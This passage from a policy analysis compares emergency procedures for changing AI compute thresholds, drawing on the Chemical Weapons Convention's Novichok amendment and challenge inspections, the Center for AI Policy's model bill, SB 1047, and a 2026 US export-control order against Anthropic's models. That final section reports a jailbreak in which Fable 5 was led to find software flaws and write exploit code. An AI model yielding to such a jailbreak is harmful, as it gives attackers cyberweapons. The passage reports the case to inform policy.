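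The comparison is much weaker for a ban on training. An investor can close a short position by buying the shares back. If a regulator lets a reporting threshold lapse by mistake, it can restore the threshold and see every position that is still open. A developer can't untrain a model, and deleting it doesn't help if copies have spread. If a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP lapsed for 317 days, a facility with 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could train about 137 models of that size, and all of them would still exist when the ban returned.

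Automatic expiry after three months therefore suits a rule that only requires developers to report, since the worst result of an early lapse is missing information. For a ban, legislators would need to combine expiry with another safeguard, such as a rule that no run above the emergency limit may begin until the voting body has met and decided.

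## The Chemical Weapons Convention and votes that block instead of approve

MIRI's drafts draw more on arms control than on financial regulation, and much of their structure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. This treaty, in force since 1997, has 193 member states and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty from The Hague, has the same three organs as MIRI's September draft: a yearly conference of all members, an Executive Council (41 seats in the OPCW), and a technical staff, including inspectors, under a Director-General.

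The convention's negotiators faced a problem much like that of AI treaty drafters. Chemicals have many peaceful uses, private companies make most of them, and chemists keep inventing more. The negotiators therefore banned every toxic chemical that anyone intends to use as a weapon, including chemicals not yet discovered. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* explains that verification relies on three lists, called schedules, because no inspectorate could monitor every chemical. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, and carries the strictest duties. A compute threshold similarly picks out the activity that inspectors should examine.

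Scher and colleagues also cite the convention as evidence that governments accept intrusive checks. Its members have declared 97 chemical weapons factories, and the United States passed a law in 1998 to make private companies comply. They add that a precedent shows that a mechanism is feasible but doesn't guarantee that it would work for AI.

### Changing the lists

Amending the convention itself is very hard. At least a third of the members must support holding an amendment conference. At the conference, a majority of all members must vote in favour and none may vote against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment.

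Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides a simplified procedure for technical and administrative changes to the annexes, and all changes to the lists of chemicals go through it.

1. A member state sends a proposal to the Director-General, who evaluates its consequences within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
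3. Members have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes the decision.
4. If any member objects, the full conference decides at its next session. It tries to reach consensus first, but can then decide by two thirds of the members present and voting.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members, unless the Council recommends or the conference chooses a different period.

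Step 3 is a non-objection rule that applies to both approvals and rejections. One state can delay a change but can't veto one that two thirds of the voters support. MIRI's September draft has a similar 90-day rule for treaty amendments, but no vote follows an objection.

The negotiators excluded the detailed rules for short-notice inspections from the simplified procedure, so nobody can weaken those rules by presenting the change as a technical matter. MIRI's drafts, by contrast, classify the training thresholds as technical.

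### The Novichok amendment

Members first used the procedure to change the lists after an attack in England. On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. On 30 June, a woman in nearby Amesbury sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison, and died in July.

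The chemical was not on any of the lists, although Western governments had known about Novichoks since the 1990s. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), those governments kept quiet during the treaty negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and to avoid publicising a new class of weapon. An AI regulator might face the same dilemma, because if a Director-General suddenly cut a compute threshold by 86%, everyone would learn that somebody had found a way to train models with much less compute.

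In April 2018, Guatemala asked whether the poisoning might lead to a change in the lists, and Russia asked the OPCW's staff to draft one. Kelle (2022) notes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that those calling for a change had not fully understood that a member state must formally propose one. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so on 16 October, 226 days after the attack.

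| Stage | Time allowed | Completed | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| Council's recommendation | 90 days from the proposal | 14 January 2019 | 31 more |
| Russia's objection | 90 days | 9 April 2019 | 85 |
| Decision by the conference | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 232 |
| Notice to members | No limit | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
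| Entry into force | 180 days | 7 June 2020 | 180 |

The process took 600 days from the proposal and 826 from the attack. MIRI's thirty-day emergency change would have expired before the Director-General had finished evaluating the proposal. Even without an objection, the procedure would have taken about 360 days.

Members could perhaps have saved several months without changing the treaty. Under *The Conference of the States Parties* in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference must hold a special session within 30 days if the Council requests one, or if a member requests one with the support of a third of the membership. A special session would arguably count as the "next session" that decides on a disputed change. The conference could then also have shortened the 180 days.

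### What the objection achieved

According to the Arms Control Association, Russia called the joint proposal politically motivated but did not block it in the Council. The OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019) records that members adopted the recommendation by consensus and that Russia "disassociated itself from the consensus". Russia then objected about five days before the objection period ended.

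Russia had also made a rival proposal with five parts. In February 2019, the Council voted to reject it, largely because the technical staff had found that the fifth part didn't meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Burundi objected to the rejection on the same day that Russia objected to the joint proposal, so both proposals went to the conference.

Over the following months, Russia offered to merge the two proposals. The sponsors of the joint proposal refused, and in September Russia dropped the fifth part of its proposal. The conference then adopted both proposals together by consensus. The joint proposal added two large families of Novichoks. Russia's added one further Novichok and two families of carbamates, an unrelated type of nerve agent that the United States had studied during the Cold War.

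The objection delayed the change by about eight months but also led to a wider list that Russia accepted. Costanzi and Koblentz call the result a victory for diplomacy. That seems fair, though the delay was tolerable only because the convention had always banned the use of Novichoks as weapons. Listing them added duties to declare facilities and admit inspectors.

A similar delay would do more harm under an AI treaty. The November draft forbids building superintelligence "by any means", which resembles the convention's general ban. But it doesn't presume that developers who train below its limits have this aim, so an accuser would have to prove it. If members took 600 days to lower the training limit from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP after a discovery as large as the transformer, then in that time sixteen unmonitored H100s could train five models in succession at the proposed new limit without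 breaking the old one.

### Work already under way, and chemicals still missing

The convention does not specify when states must declare existing work on newly listed chemicals. The OPCW's staff addressed this in *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), which distinguishes four situations based on whether a state has already declared the facility and whether the work has begun. Facilities already working with the chemicals could continue without a 180-day pause if their governments made any necessary declarations by 2 October 2020.

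Letting work continue makes sense for small laboratories that study antidotes, but a similar rule for AI would be riskier because a training run might finish before the declaration was due.

Long notice also gives states time to remove things they would otherwise have to declare. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that members need not declare facilities they dismantled before the change took effect. In April 2018, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, Novichoks originated. If it finished before June 2020, it would not have to declare the site under the new rules.

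The new lists soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, about ten weeks after they took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Kelle reports that OPCW tests found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed. Training compute thresholds have a comparable weakness, because they don't count capability that developers gain at inference.

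### Inspections that go ahead unless the Council stops them

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control. The requesting state sends its evidence to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. If the request contains the required information, preparations begin at once, and the inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. Inspectors may then spend up to 84 hours at the site.

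The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all its members, and the Council must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The requesting and inspected states can't vote.

Blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, three quarters of the Council's 41 members, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members vote for it, abstain or are absent. If both states in the dispute sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote but blocking still takes 31 votes, so nine are enough. Under the Council's usual two-thirds rule for matters of substance, an inspection would need 28 votes in favour, and 14 members could prevent it by withholding their votes. A suspected state might well find 14 members willing at least to abstain, but it would struggle to persuade 31 governments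 to vote openly against an inspection.

A state also cannot block an inspection by prolonging the debate. If the Council is still deliberating after 12 hours, the inspection goes ahead, and under the article the deliberations must not delay it. The negotiators wanted speed because a state with something to hide can use any delay to move or destroy it. According to an explanation cited in Trapp (2019), *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Council decides by majority, while the full conference must first seek consensus, because suspected violations need prompt decisions and a consensus rule would make those decisions easy to block.

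The article also lets the inspected state shield sensitive equipment and information unrelated to the treaty, and it requires inspectors to be as unintrusive as their task allows. Afterwards, the Council reviews whether the request was an abuse and may consider charging the requesting state some of the cost.

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the convention's but reversed the voting rule, so that the United States and China must both approve an inspection first. If they had copied Article IX exactly, neither country on the two-member council could ever have stopped an inspection requested by the other, because stopping one would take both votes and the requesting government could not vote. Negotiators for a country with secret military data centres would probably refuse such a rule. It would be easier to accept with a larger council, because an inspected state could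 then hope to persuade the other members that a request was abusive.

The same idea could apply to emergency thresholds. In MIRI's fifteen-member council, a lower threshold would stay in force unless twelve members voted to end it, so boycotting the vote would help preserve it. But a mistaken threshold could do more damage than a mistaken inspection, which is over within days. The rule would also need a fixed expiry date, or four governments could keep an unnecessary ban in place for years.

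### Why no state has requested one

As far as public records show, no challenge inspection has taken place under the convention. The Council hasn't blocked any, since no state has requested one. Trapp, who spent 13 years on the OPCW's staff, suggests that in the case of Syria, governments feared the political risk of a formal accusation and worried that a failed inspection would damage the procedure.

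When reports of chemical attacks in Syria resumed in 2014, the Director-General instead set up two special teams with the Syrian government's consent. One investigated reported attacks and the other examined gaps in Syria's declaration of its weapons. Trapp regards this flexibility as useful but sees drawbacks. Because members had never negotiated the teams' terms of reference, the teams' work depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and critics could more easily accuse the teams of bias.

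Members gained an even stronger power in September 2013, when the Council told the staff to inspect any site that a member identified as part of Syria's weapons programme, unless the Director-General considered an inspection unwarranted or the states settled the matter by consultation. The Council had no right to stop these inspections, yet no member ever requested one.

Some critics think governments were too cautious about requesting inspections. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions their choice of one target. Inspectors might have found nothing, or Syria might have refused them entry, but either result would have given other governments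 more to judge by than an allegation.

This history suggests that a strong default helps only if someone is willing to start the procedure. MIRI's emergency power may have an advantage here, because an official with a duty to act can lower a threshold without accusing any particular country. But under the November draft, a Director-General who wants a second term needs the support of both governments, and so has a reason to avoid annoying either.

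### How members got round a deadlock over Syria

The dispute over Syria also shows what members can do when a smaller body is deadlocked. In 2015, the UN Security Council set up a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The investigation blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, including one on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed attempts to extend the investigation, and it ended that November.

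No member of the OPCW's Executive Council has a veto, but the Council could not agree either. Iran and Russia sponsored a draft decision questioning the findings, while Colombia, Estonia, Saudi Arabia and the United States sponsored one accepting them. Neither draft passed. During its first fifteen years, the Council had decided almost everything by consensus. Trapp quotes a scholar who called this habit a "culture of deferral".

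After the Salisbury attack, Britain called for the OPCW to identify attackers itself. Supporters used the rule on special sessions to take the question to all members, and on 27 June 2018 the conference approved the proposal by 82 votes to 24. It needed two thirds of the votes for and against, or 71 of 106. The conference told the OPCW's staff to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It also let the Director-General help any member that asked for expert help identifying attackers.

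Russia and some other members objected that the decision gave the OPCW a new function and so was really an amendment to the convention. If they were right, a single vote against would have defeated it, and 24 members voted against.

The counterargument is that the conference was using powers it already had. The convention requires it to oversee implementation, promote the treaty's purpose and review compliance. The existing inspection system, as Trapp describes it, also includes investigations of alleged use, which are meant to trace a weapon's origin if possible. Tracing the origin is close to identifying the attacker, but this doesn't settle how far the conference can extend the staff's work. Trapp considers the decision legally binding. The stronger argument for Russia's position is that a majority able to decide what counts as an amendment could avoid the protection that the amendment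 rules give other states.

The disagreement continued after the vote. Later in 2018, members fought over the new investigation team's budget, and a conference to review the treaty ended without agreement on a final document. In April 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks in late March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the Executive Council then approved a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. The decision needed 28 votes, two thirds of all Council members, so it would have failed if two supporters had abstained, even with only three members opposed. In April 2021, the full conference suspended Syria's right to vote.

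Going to the full membership worked because the convention has a conference that can overrule a minority. MIRI's November draft gives other countries no such body to turn to if the United States and China disagree. Even if it did, they would need to act much faster than the OPCW's members, who voted seven months after Russia's last veto.

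## The Center for AI Policy's model bill and its emergency chapter

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 US model bill leaves most decisions to one official, so changing a threshold or stopping a training run doesn't require a majority vote. This avoids the risk of a stalled vote, which the OPCW's members encountered over Syria.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a research and advocacy group in Washington, wrote the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act as a template for legislators and first published it in March 2024. CAIP's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) links the bill to one part of an action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI. CAIP formally announced the bill a month later in its *Release* (2024), in which executive director Jason Green-Lowe argued that the government must be ready to intervene rapidly in an AI emergency. CAIP published a revised version, the Responsible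 AI Act of 2025, in April 2025.

Neither text became law. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the later one as "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was then discussing, but also as something like the minimum needed to protect humanity.

### One agency, four tiers and four permits

The 2024 bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an Administrator whom the President would appoint with the Senate's consent. The bill sorts AI systems into four tiers. *RTFB*, a long commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the provisions in order.

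| Tier | Which systems belong to it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 FLOP, and no reason to place it higher | Register the training plan and test every month |
| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or abilities at or near the frontier | Obtain permits |
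| Extremely high concern | The agency defines this within 12 months | The agency sets deployment rules within 30 months |

The 10^24 figure therefore screens systems rather than banning them. If a medium-concern system scores 80% on any of the benchmarks that the bill specifies, it becomes a high-concern system, and its developer must stop training and report to the agency. No official has to order the stop. Mowshowitz would have set the compute figure higher.

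High-concern work needs separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and deployment. Three randomly selected officials, called "AI Judges", have 60 days to decide each application. An applicant who loses can appeal to a board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts.

By 1 September each year, the Administrator must review the thresholds for the high-concern tier and correct any that are inadequate. Mowshowitz objects that this review can only tighten the thresholds, because a needlessly strict threshold is still adequate. He would have the Administrator also ask whether each threshold is necessary.

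### Changing a threshold by rule

Section 6 of the model legislation lets the Administrator change its technical thresholds by regulation at any time, without waiting for September. It gives better algorithms as one possible reason for a change. Many American laws delegate power in this way. LawAI, a legal research institute, cites the federal pesticide statute, which defines a pest to include any organism "the Administrator declares to be a pest".

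The ordinary procedure has four steps.

1. The agency publishes a proposal and invites public comment.
2. It sends the final rule to Congress. A major rule then waits 60 days before taking effect.
3. Congress can strike the rule down with a joint resolution of disapproval. This needs a majority in both houses and the President's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto.
4. Anyone the rule harms can challenge it in court.

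A facility with 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could train about 25 models of just under 10^24 FLOP during the 60-day wait. The bill lets the Administrator waive the wait when necessary "to reduce or contain a major security risk". Existing law lets the President waive it in an emergency by executive order. It also lets an agency skip both public comment and the wait if it has "good cause", though courts interpret the term narrowly.

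An Administrator with good cause could thus lower the threshold from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP within days of a discovery as large as the transformer. This would in effect be an emergency change, but the Administrator would not have to declare an emergency. Unlike a change by MIRI's Director-General, it would not expire or need a confirmation vote.

Congress could still object, but if it doesn't, it is treated as consenting, as the EU's institutions are under the AI Act. Objecting is harder for Congress than for the EU's institutions, because the President who chose the Administrator can veto the objection. If everyone votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives could sustain the veto.

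Even if Congress rejects a rule, the Administrator might be able to issue a similar one. The Congressional Review Act, the law behind steps 2 and 3, normally forbids an agency to reissue a disapproved rule in substantially the same form. Under the model bill, a rule counts as different if it changes at least one material threshold or consequence by 20%. If Congress rejected a threshold of 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the Administrator could respond with an even stricter one of 1.1 × 10^23.

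A 20% difference means very little here. If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by 20% in about 74 days, which makes a fixed threshold too generous by that amount. Mowshowitz, who defends most of the bill, calls the clause "clearly shenanigans" and would delete it.

The bill also limits how courts can review rules that make the definitions or scoring criteria for frontier AI stricter. A judge may weaken or set aside such a rule only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the Administrator exceeded the powers in the Act. Ordinarily, a challenger can win by showing that an agency reasoned badly, without proving that the danger is absent.

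Rules that loosen restrictions do not get this protection. The difference follows from the view that a wrongly loosened threshold is harder to undo than a wrongly tightened one, but the protection covers rules that tighten restrictions carelessly almost as well as those that do so carefully.

The Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing determinations made under it, so it is doubtful that judges could review the finding of a major security risk that lets a rule skip the 60 days. Mowshowitz believes they could at least review that finding.

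### Orders in an emergency

The emergency chapter deals with stopping work. By Mowshowitz's account, the President may declare an emergency because of a national security risk related to AI. The government can then:

- suspend permits, or halt particular work on frontier AI
- require safety precautions
- seize model weights or limit access to hardware
- impose a general moratorium.

A final clause covers any other action consistent with the Act that the Administrator considers necessary against an imminent major security risk.

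In his Reason article *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, describes how officials would enforce these orders. They could seize and destroy hardware and software, remove people from buildings, and call on the FBI and federal marshals. Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps within their power to comply would commit a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. By comparison, using a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanour.

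The Administrator can act before the President does, but Chilson and Green-Lowe disagreed about how long such an order would last. Chilson wrote that the Administrator alone could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months. Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied that the powers lapse after two months unless the President approves them. Green-Lowe headed the group that drafted the bill, so he is the better source on what it was meant to do. But a company under a shutdown order would want the bill to state the time limit unambiguously.

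On his reading, the bill sets time limits for emergency orders but none for new thresholds.

| Measure | Who can start it | How long it lasts without further approval | What happens if Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold, by rule | Administrator | No limit | It stands |
| Emergency orders before presidential approval | Administrator | Two months | They lapse unless the President approves |
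| Declared emergency | President | Up to a year | It ends |

The rule in the last row reverses the usual American default. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can renew an emergency every year, and Congress can end one only by passing a law, which the president may veto. Presidents have kept an emergency over Iran in force since 1979. Under the model bill, an AI emergency needs Congress's support to last more than a year, so it ends if Congress deadlocks. This is a strong safeguard if the president can't declare a new emergency the next day.

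The one-year limit doesn't apply to thresholds that the Administrator changes by rule. A year is long enough to take a stricter rule through public comment, so some restrictions could outlast the emergency that prompted them. ESMA's lower reporting threshold became permanent in much the same way.

The Administrator would also have difficulty knowing when to act. The statistical method that Ho and colleagues tested is so slow that the Administrator's two months could run out before it detected a sudden acceleration. The Administrator would have to rely on faster signals, such as a developer's test results or a report from inside a company. A federal bill of July 2026 would require outside auditors to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to a cabinet secretary within 72 hours, according to Representative Trahan's office (2026).

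### Courts and compensation

Section 6 provides that nothing in it limits the emergency powers, so its rules on congressional disapproval do not restrain emergency orders. It cites those powers as "Section 11", but in the April 2024 text section 11 deals with permit appeals and the emergency chapter is section 16. A court would probably treat the wrong number as a drafting error.

A company can ordinarily ask a federal court to set aside an agency's order as unlawful or arbitrary. The President's declaration would be harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs such claims. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security. A court could still suspend an order while it heard the case, but it would have to weigh the company's losses against a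 danger it might be unable to assess independently.

According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the 2025 revision provides compensation for innocent parties. CAIP's 2024 announcement mentions emergency powers but not compensation. The clause is valuable because the Constitution's guarantee of payment for property the government takes may not protect owners in an emergency. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied compensation to oil companies after the American army destroyed their Manila depots to keep the Japanese from using them.

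Compensation might also make officials more willing to act, since a mistaken order would no longer ruin an innocent company. It could make them less willing if the money came out of the agency's own budget. Much depends on which companies count as innocent. A developer that had followed every condition of its permit would have a good claim, but the government might argue that the developer's model had caused the emergency.

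### One official and no vote

The bill's single Administrator cannot deadlock, and its three judges cannot tie on whether to grant a permit. The agency could still fail to act if the Administrator is too cautious to use the powers or the post is empty. The Senate could refuse to confirm anyone, and the bill makes candidates harder to find by excluding anyone who owns AI shares or has worked at a frontier laboratory within three years. An acting head could serve in the meantime, but federal law usually limits this to 210 days unless the President has sent the Senate a nomination.

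The bill offers some protection against a passive Administrator. Jules Robins, a reader who answered Mowshowitz's request for comments, praised it for giving a second official the legal standing to challenge an agency head who is not cautious enough. However, Robins worried that confidentiality rules could obstruct another safeguard, the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest. Robins also wanted fewer checks on the agency, arguing that the scheme works only if its officials share its aims.

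The President has more influence than anyone else over an Administrator who goes too far. In *Reason*, Chilson complains that the bill tries to insulate the Administrator from later governments, partly by funding the agency through its own fees and fines. But in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the President. So a new President could probably replace the Administrator on the first day, although the new Administrator would still find it easier to tighten rules than to loosen them.

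The President appoints and can dismiss the Administrator, decides whether an emergency continues after two months, and can veto Congress's objection to a new threshold. The President therefore prevails fairly quickly in a dispute with the Administrator, but together they can keep a general moratorium in force for a year unless a court intervenes or two thirds of each house votes to end it. Under MIRI's November draft, by contrast, either government could end an emergency change after thirty days by refusing to confirm it.

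### Objections to the bill

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before publication, and American courts rarely allow one. Mowshowitz replied that critics of this kind object to every AI bill, which may be true but doesn't settle whether the proposal is constitutional.

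The answer depends on whether training or releasing a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. That protection may not extend to model weights, which are numbers that a training run produces rather than text that a person writes. Duffield's objection seems stronger against the permit a developer would need to publish weights openly than against a short halt to one training run that has shown dangerous behaviour.

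Chilson objected most to the Administrator's discretion. He called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career, and singled out the rule-making section. Besides the 20% clause, this section requires courts to interpret the Act broadly and states that Congress intends to delegate policy judgements about AI safety. The drafters were responding to the "major questions" doctrine, under which the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation before an agency decides matters of great importance.

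Mowshowitz answers that Congress could not keep up with AI if it had to approve every detail. He asks what critics would want a President to do about an imminent threat without an emergency power. This is a good argument for a power to stop dangerous work. It is a weaker argument for permanent rules that Congress and the courts can hardly overturn, since lawmakers would have time to consider those. LawAI suggests a "purpose clause" that limits future updates, for example to the most advanced models or to those that materially increase a named harm. Such a clause would give courts a limit to enforce without slowing the Administrator down.

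Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, attacked the clause on what happens if a court finds part of the Act unconstitutional. Under the clause, judges should amend a defective provision rather than strike it out and leave the Act ineffective. The stated reason is that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz thinks this is good law because it preserves what Congress intended. But American judges usually regard rewriting statutes as a job for legislators, so an emergency order that relied on an unconstitutional provision might fail.

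Even sympathetic readers worried about favouritism. Officials would score permit applications partly on the applicant's reputation and its willingness to carry out its safety plans. Mowshowitz fears that they could use these criteria to refuse Elon Musk a permit or keep out newcomers. He sees no clean solution, because companies can exploit fixed rules, while discretion lets officials reward their friends. The emergency powers could also be used to favour some companies, since suspending one developer's permit gives its rivals a lead. Halting every training run above a stated size would be fairer, but would stop more harmless work.

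Some of the public argument was about what the bill covers. Chilson wrote that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons", and Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempts weather models. Both seem to overstate their case, since Mowshowitz's summary puts weather forecasting on a list of uses that qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages.

Green-Lowe also defended the bill's treatment of open-source projects. The bill would exempt them from application fees and require regulators to judge their applications fairly. These provisions may not help them much. Mowshowitz, who favours strict rules for open models, calculates that a system with public weights would fail five of the eight considerations for a deployment permit. An emergency order would come too late for such a system, because officials could not seize every copy.

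### The billion-dollar exemption and California's SB 1047

The 2025 revision is narrower. The Center for AI Policy explains that it exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, as well as makers of narrow AI with limited applications. Independent auditors must confirm that a developer has adequate safeguards before the renamed Frontier AI Administration grants a deployment permit.

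Because of the spending exemption, lowering a FLOP threshold would not bring a developer that spends less than the limit under the permit rules. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour and the chips run at half their peak speed, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.1 million, while $1 billion pays for about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The exemption also becomes more generous as algorithms improve. After a discovery as large as the transformer, $1 billion would buy what had previously cost $7.2 billion.

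The same weakness was clearer in California's SB 1047. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says the bill covered a model only if its training both used more than 10^26 operations and would cost at least $100 million at average cloud prices. After 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have updated the compute thresholds but not the monetary ones. According to Reason, an earlier version would have left the threshold to a new Frontier Model Division. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and Gizmodo reports that many people saw the veto as a way to protect OpenAI.

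CAIP's 2024 text allowed the agency to extend the law to small developers. Fixing the monetary limit would have prevented that, and would also have made a sudden cut in the compute threshold nearly useless. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the agency had lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP after a discovery as important as the transformer, the law would have newly covered only models between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, because smaller models would have cost less than $100 million.

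## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the bills that followed

In June 2026, the US government wanted two AI models withdrawn quickly but had none of the emergency powers in the Center for AI Policy's model bill. The Commerce Department instead used export controls, laws meant to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries.

The order concerned models that the American company Anthropic had already released. No compute threshold triggered it, and it did not stop any training runs. But it shows what officials do in an emergency when nobody has designed a procedure for them, and it seems to have changed what American legislators proposed next.

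### Nineteen days without the models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, ordering it not to give foreign nationals in the United States or abroad access to either model without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

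The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not give the facts behind this fear. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

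The order took effect immediately, without a formal hearing. It applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The administration says that it did warn Anthropic. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that it had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials published no written request, so outsiders cannot tell what they asked for or how long they gave Anthropic to do it.

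Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

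Lutnick relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June, he let named organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. He cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

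No vote, judgment or expiry date forced that decision. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* reports that Commerce also reserved the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The emergency measure therefore left one company bound by promises that no statute describes.

### Did Commerce have the power?

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because they might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

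Commerce gives this kind of notice in private "is-informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern specific customers, and a ban covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* criticises the mismatch between the order and the military-intelligence rule, which applies to a defined set of countries. Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence to serve both a Canadian accountant and a Russian intelligence officer.

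It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never the model's weights. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that those opinions were still on the department's website. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

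Commerce could reply that access leaks technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on many of the original model's answers. The Harvard essay compares this with compiled software. An expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from a compiled program, yet the regulations do not treat giving that program to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein thinks the government's authority is at least plausible. For example, an answer that helped somebody build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but Commerce could extend the argument to every answer only if Anthropic's filters did not work.

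Commerce's procedure is also open to challenge because section 4817 applies interim controls to technologies identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order had undergone no interagency review and did not need one. He was relying on Commerce's usual practice for is-informed letters, which doesn't answer the objection based on section 4817.

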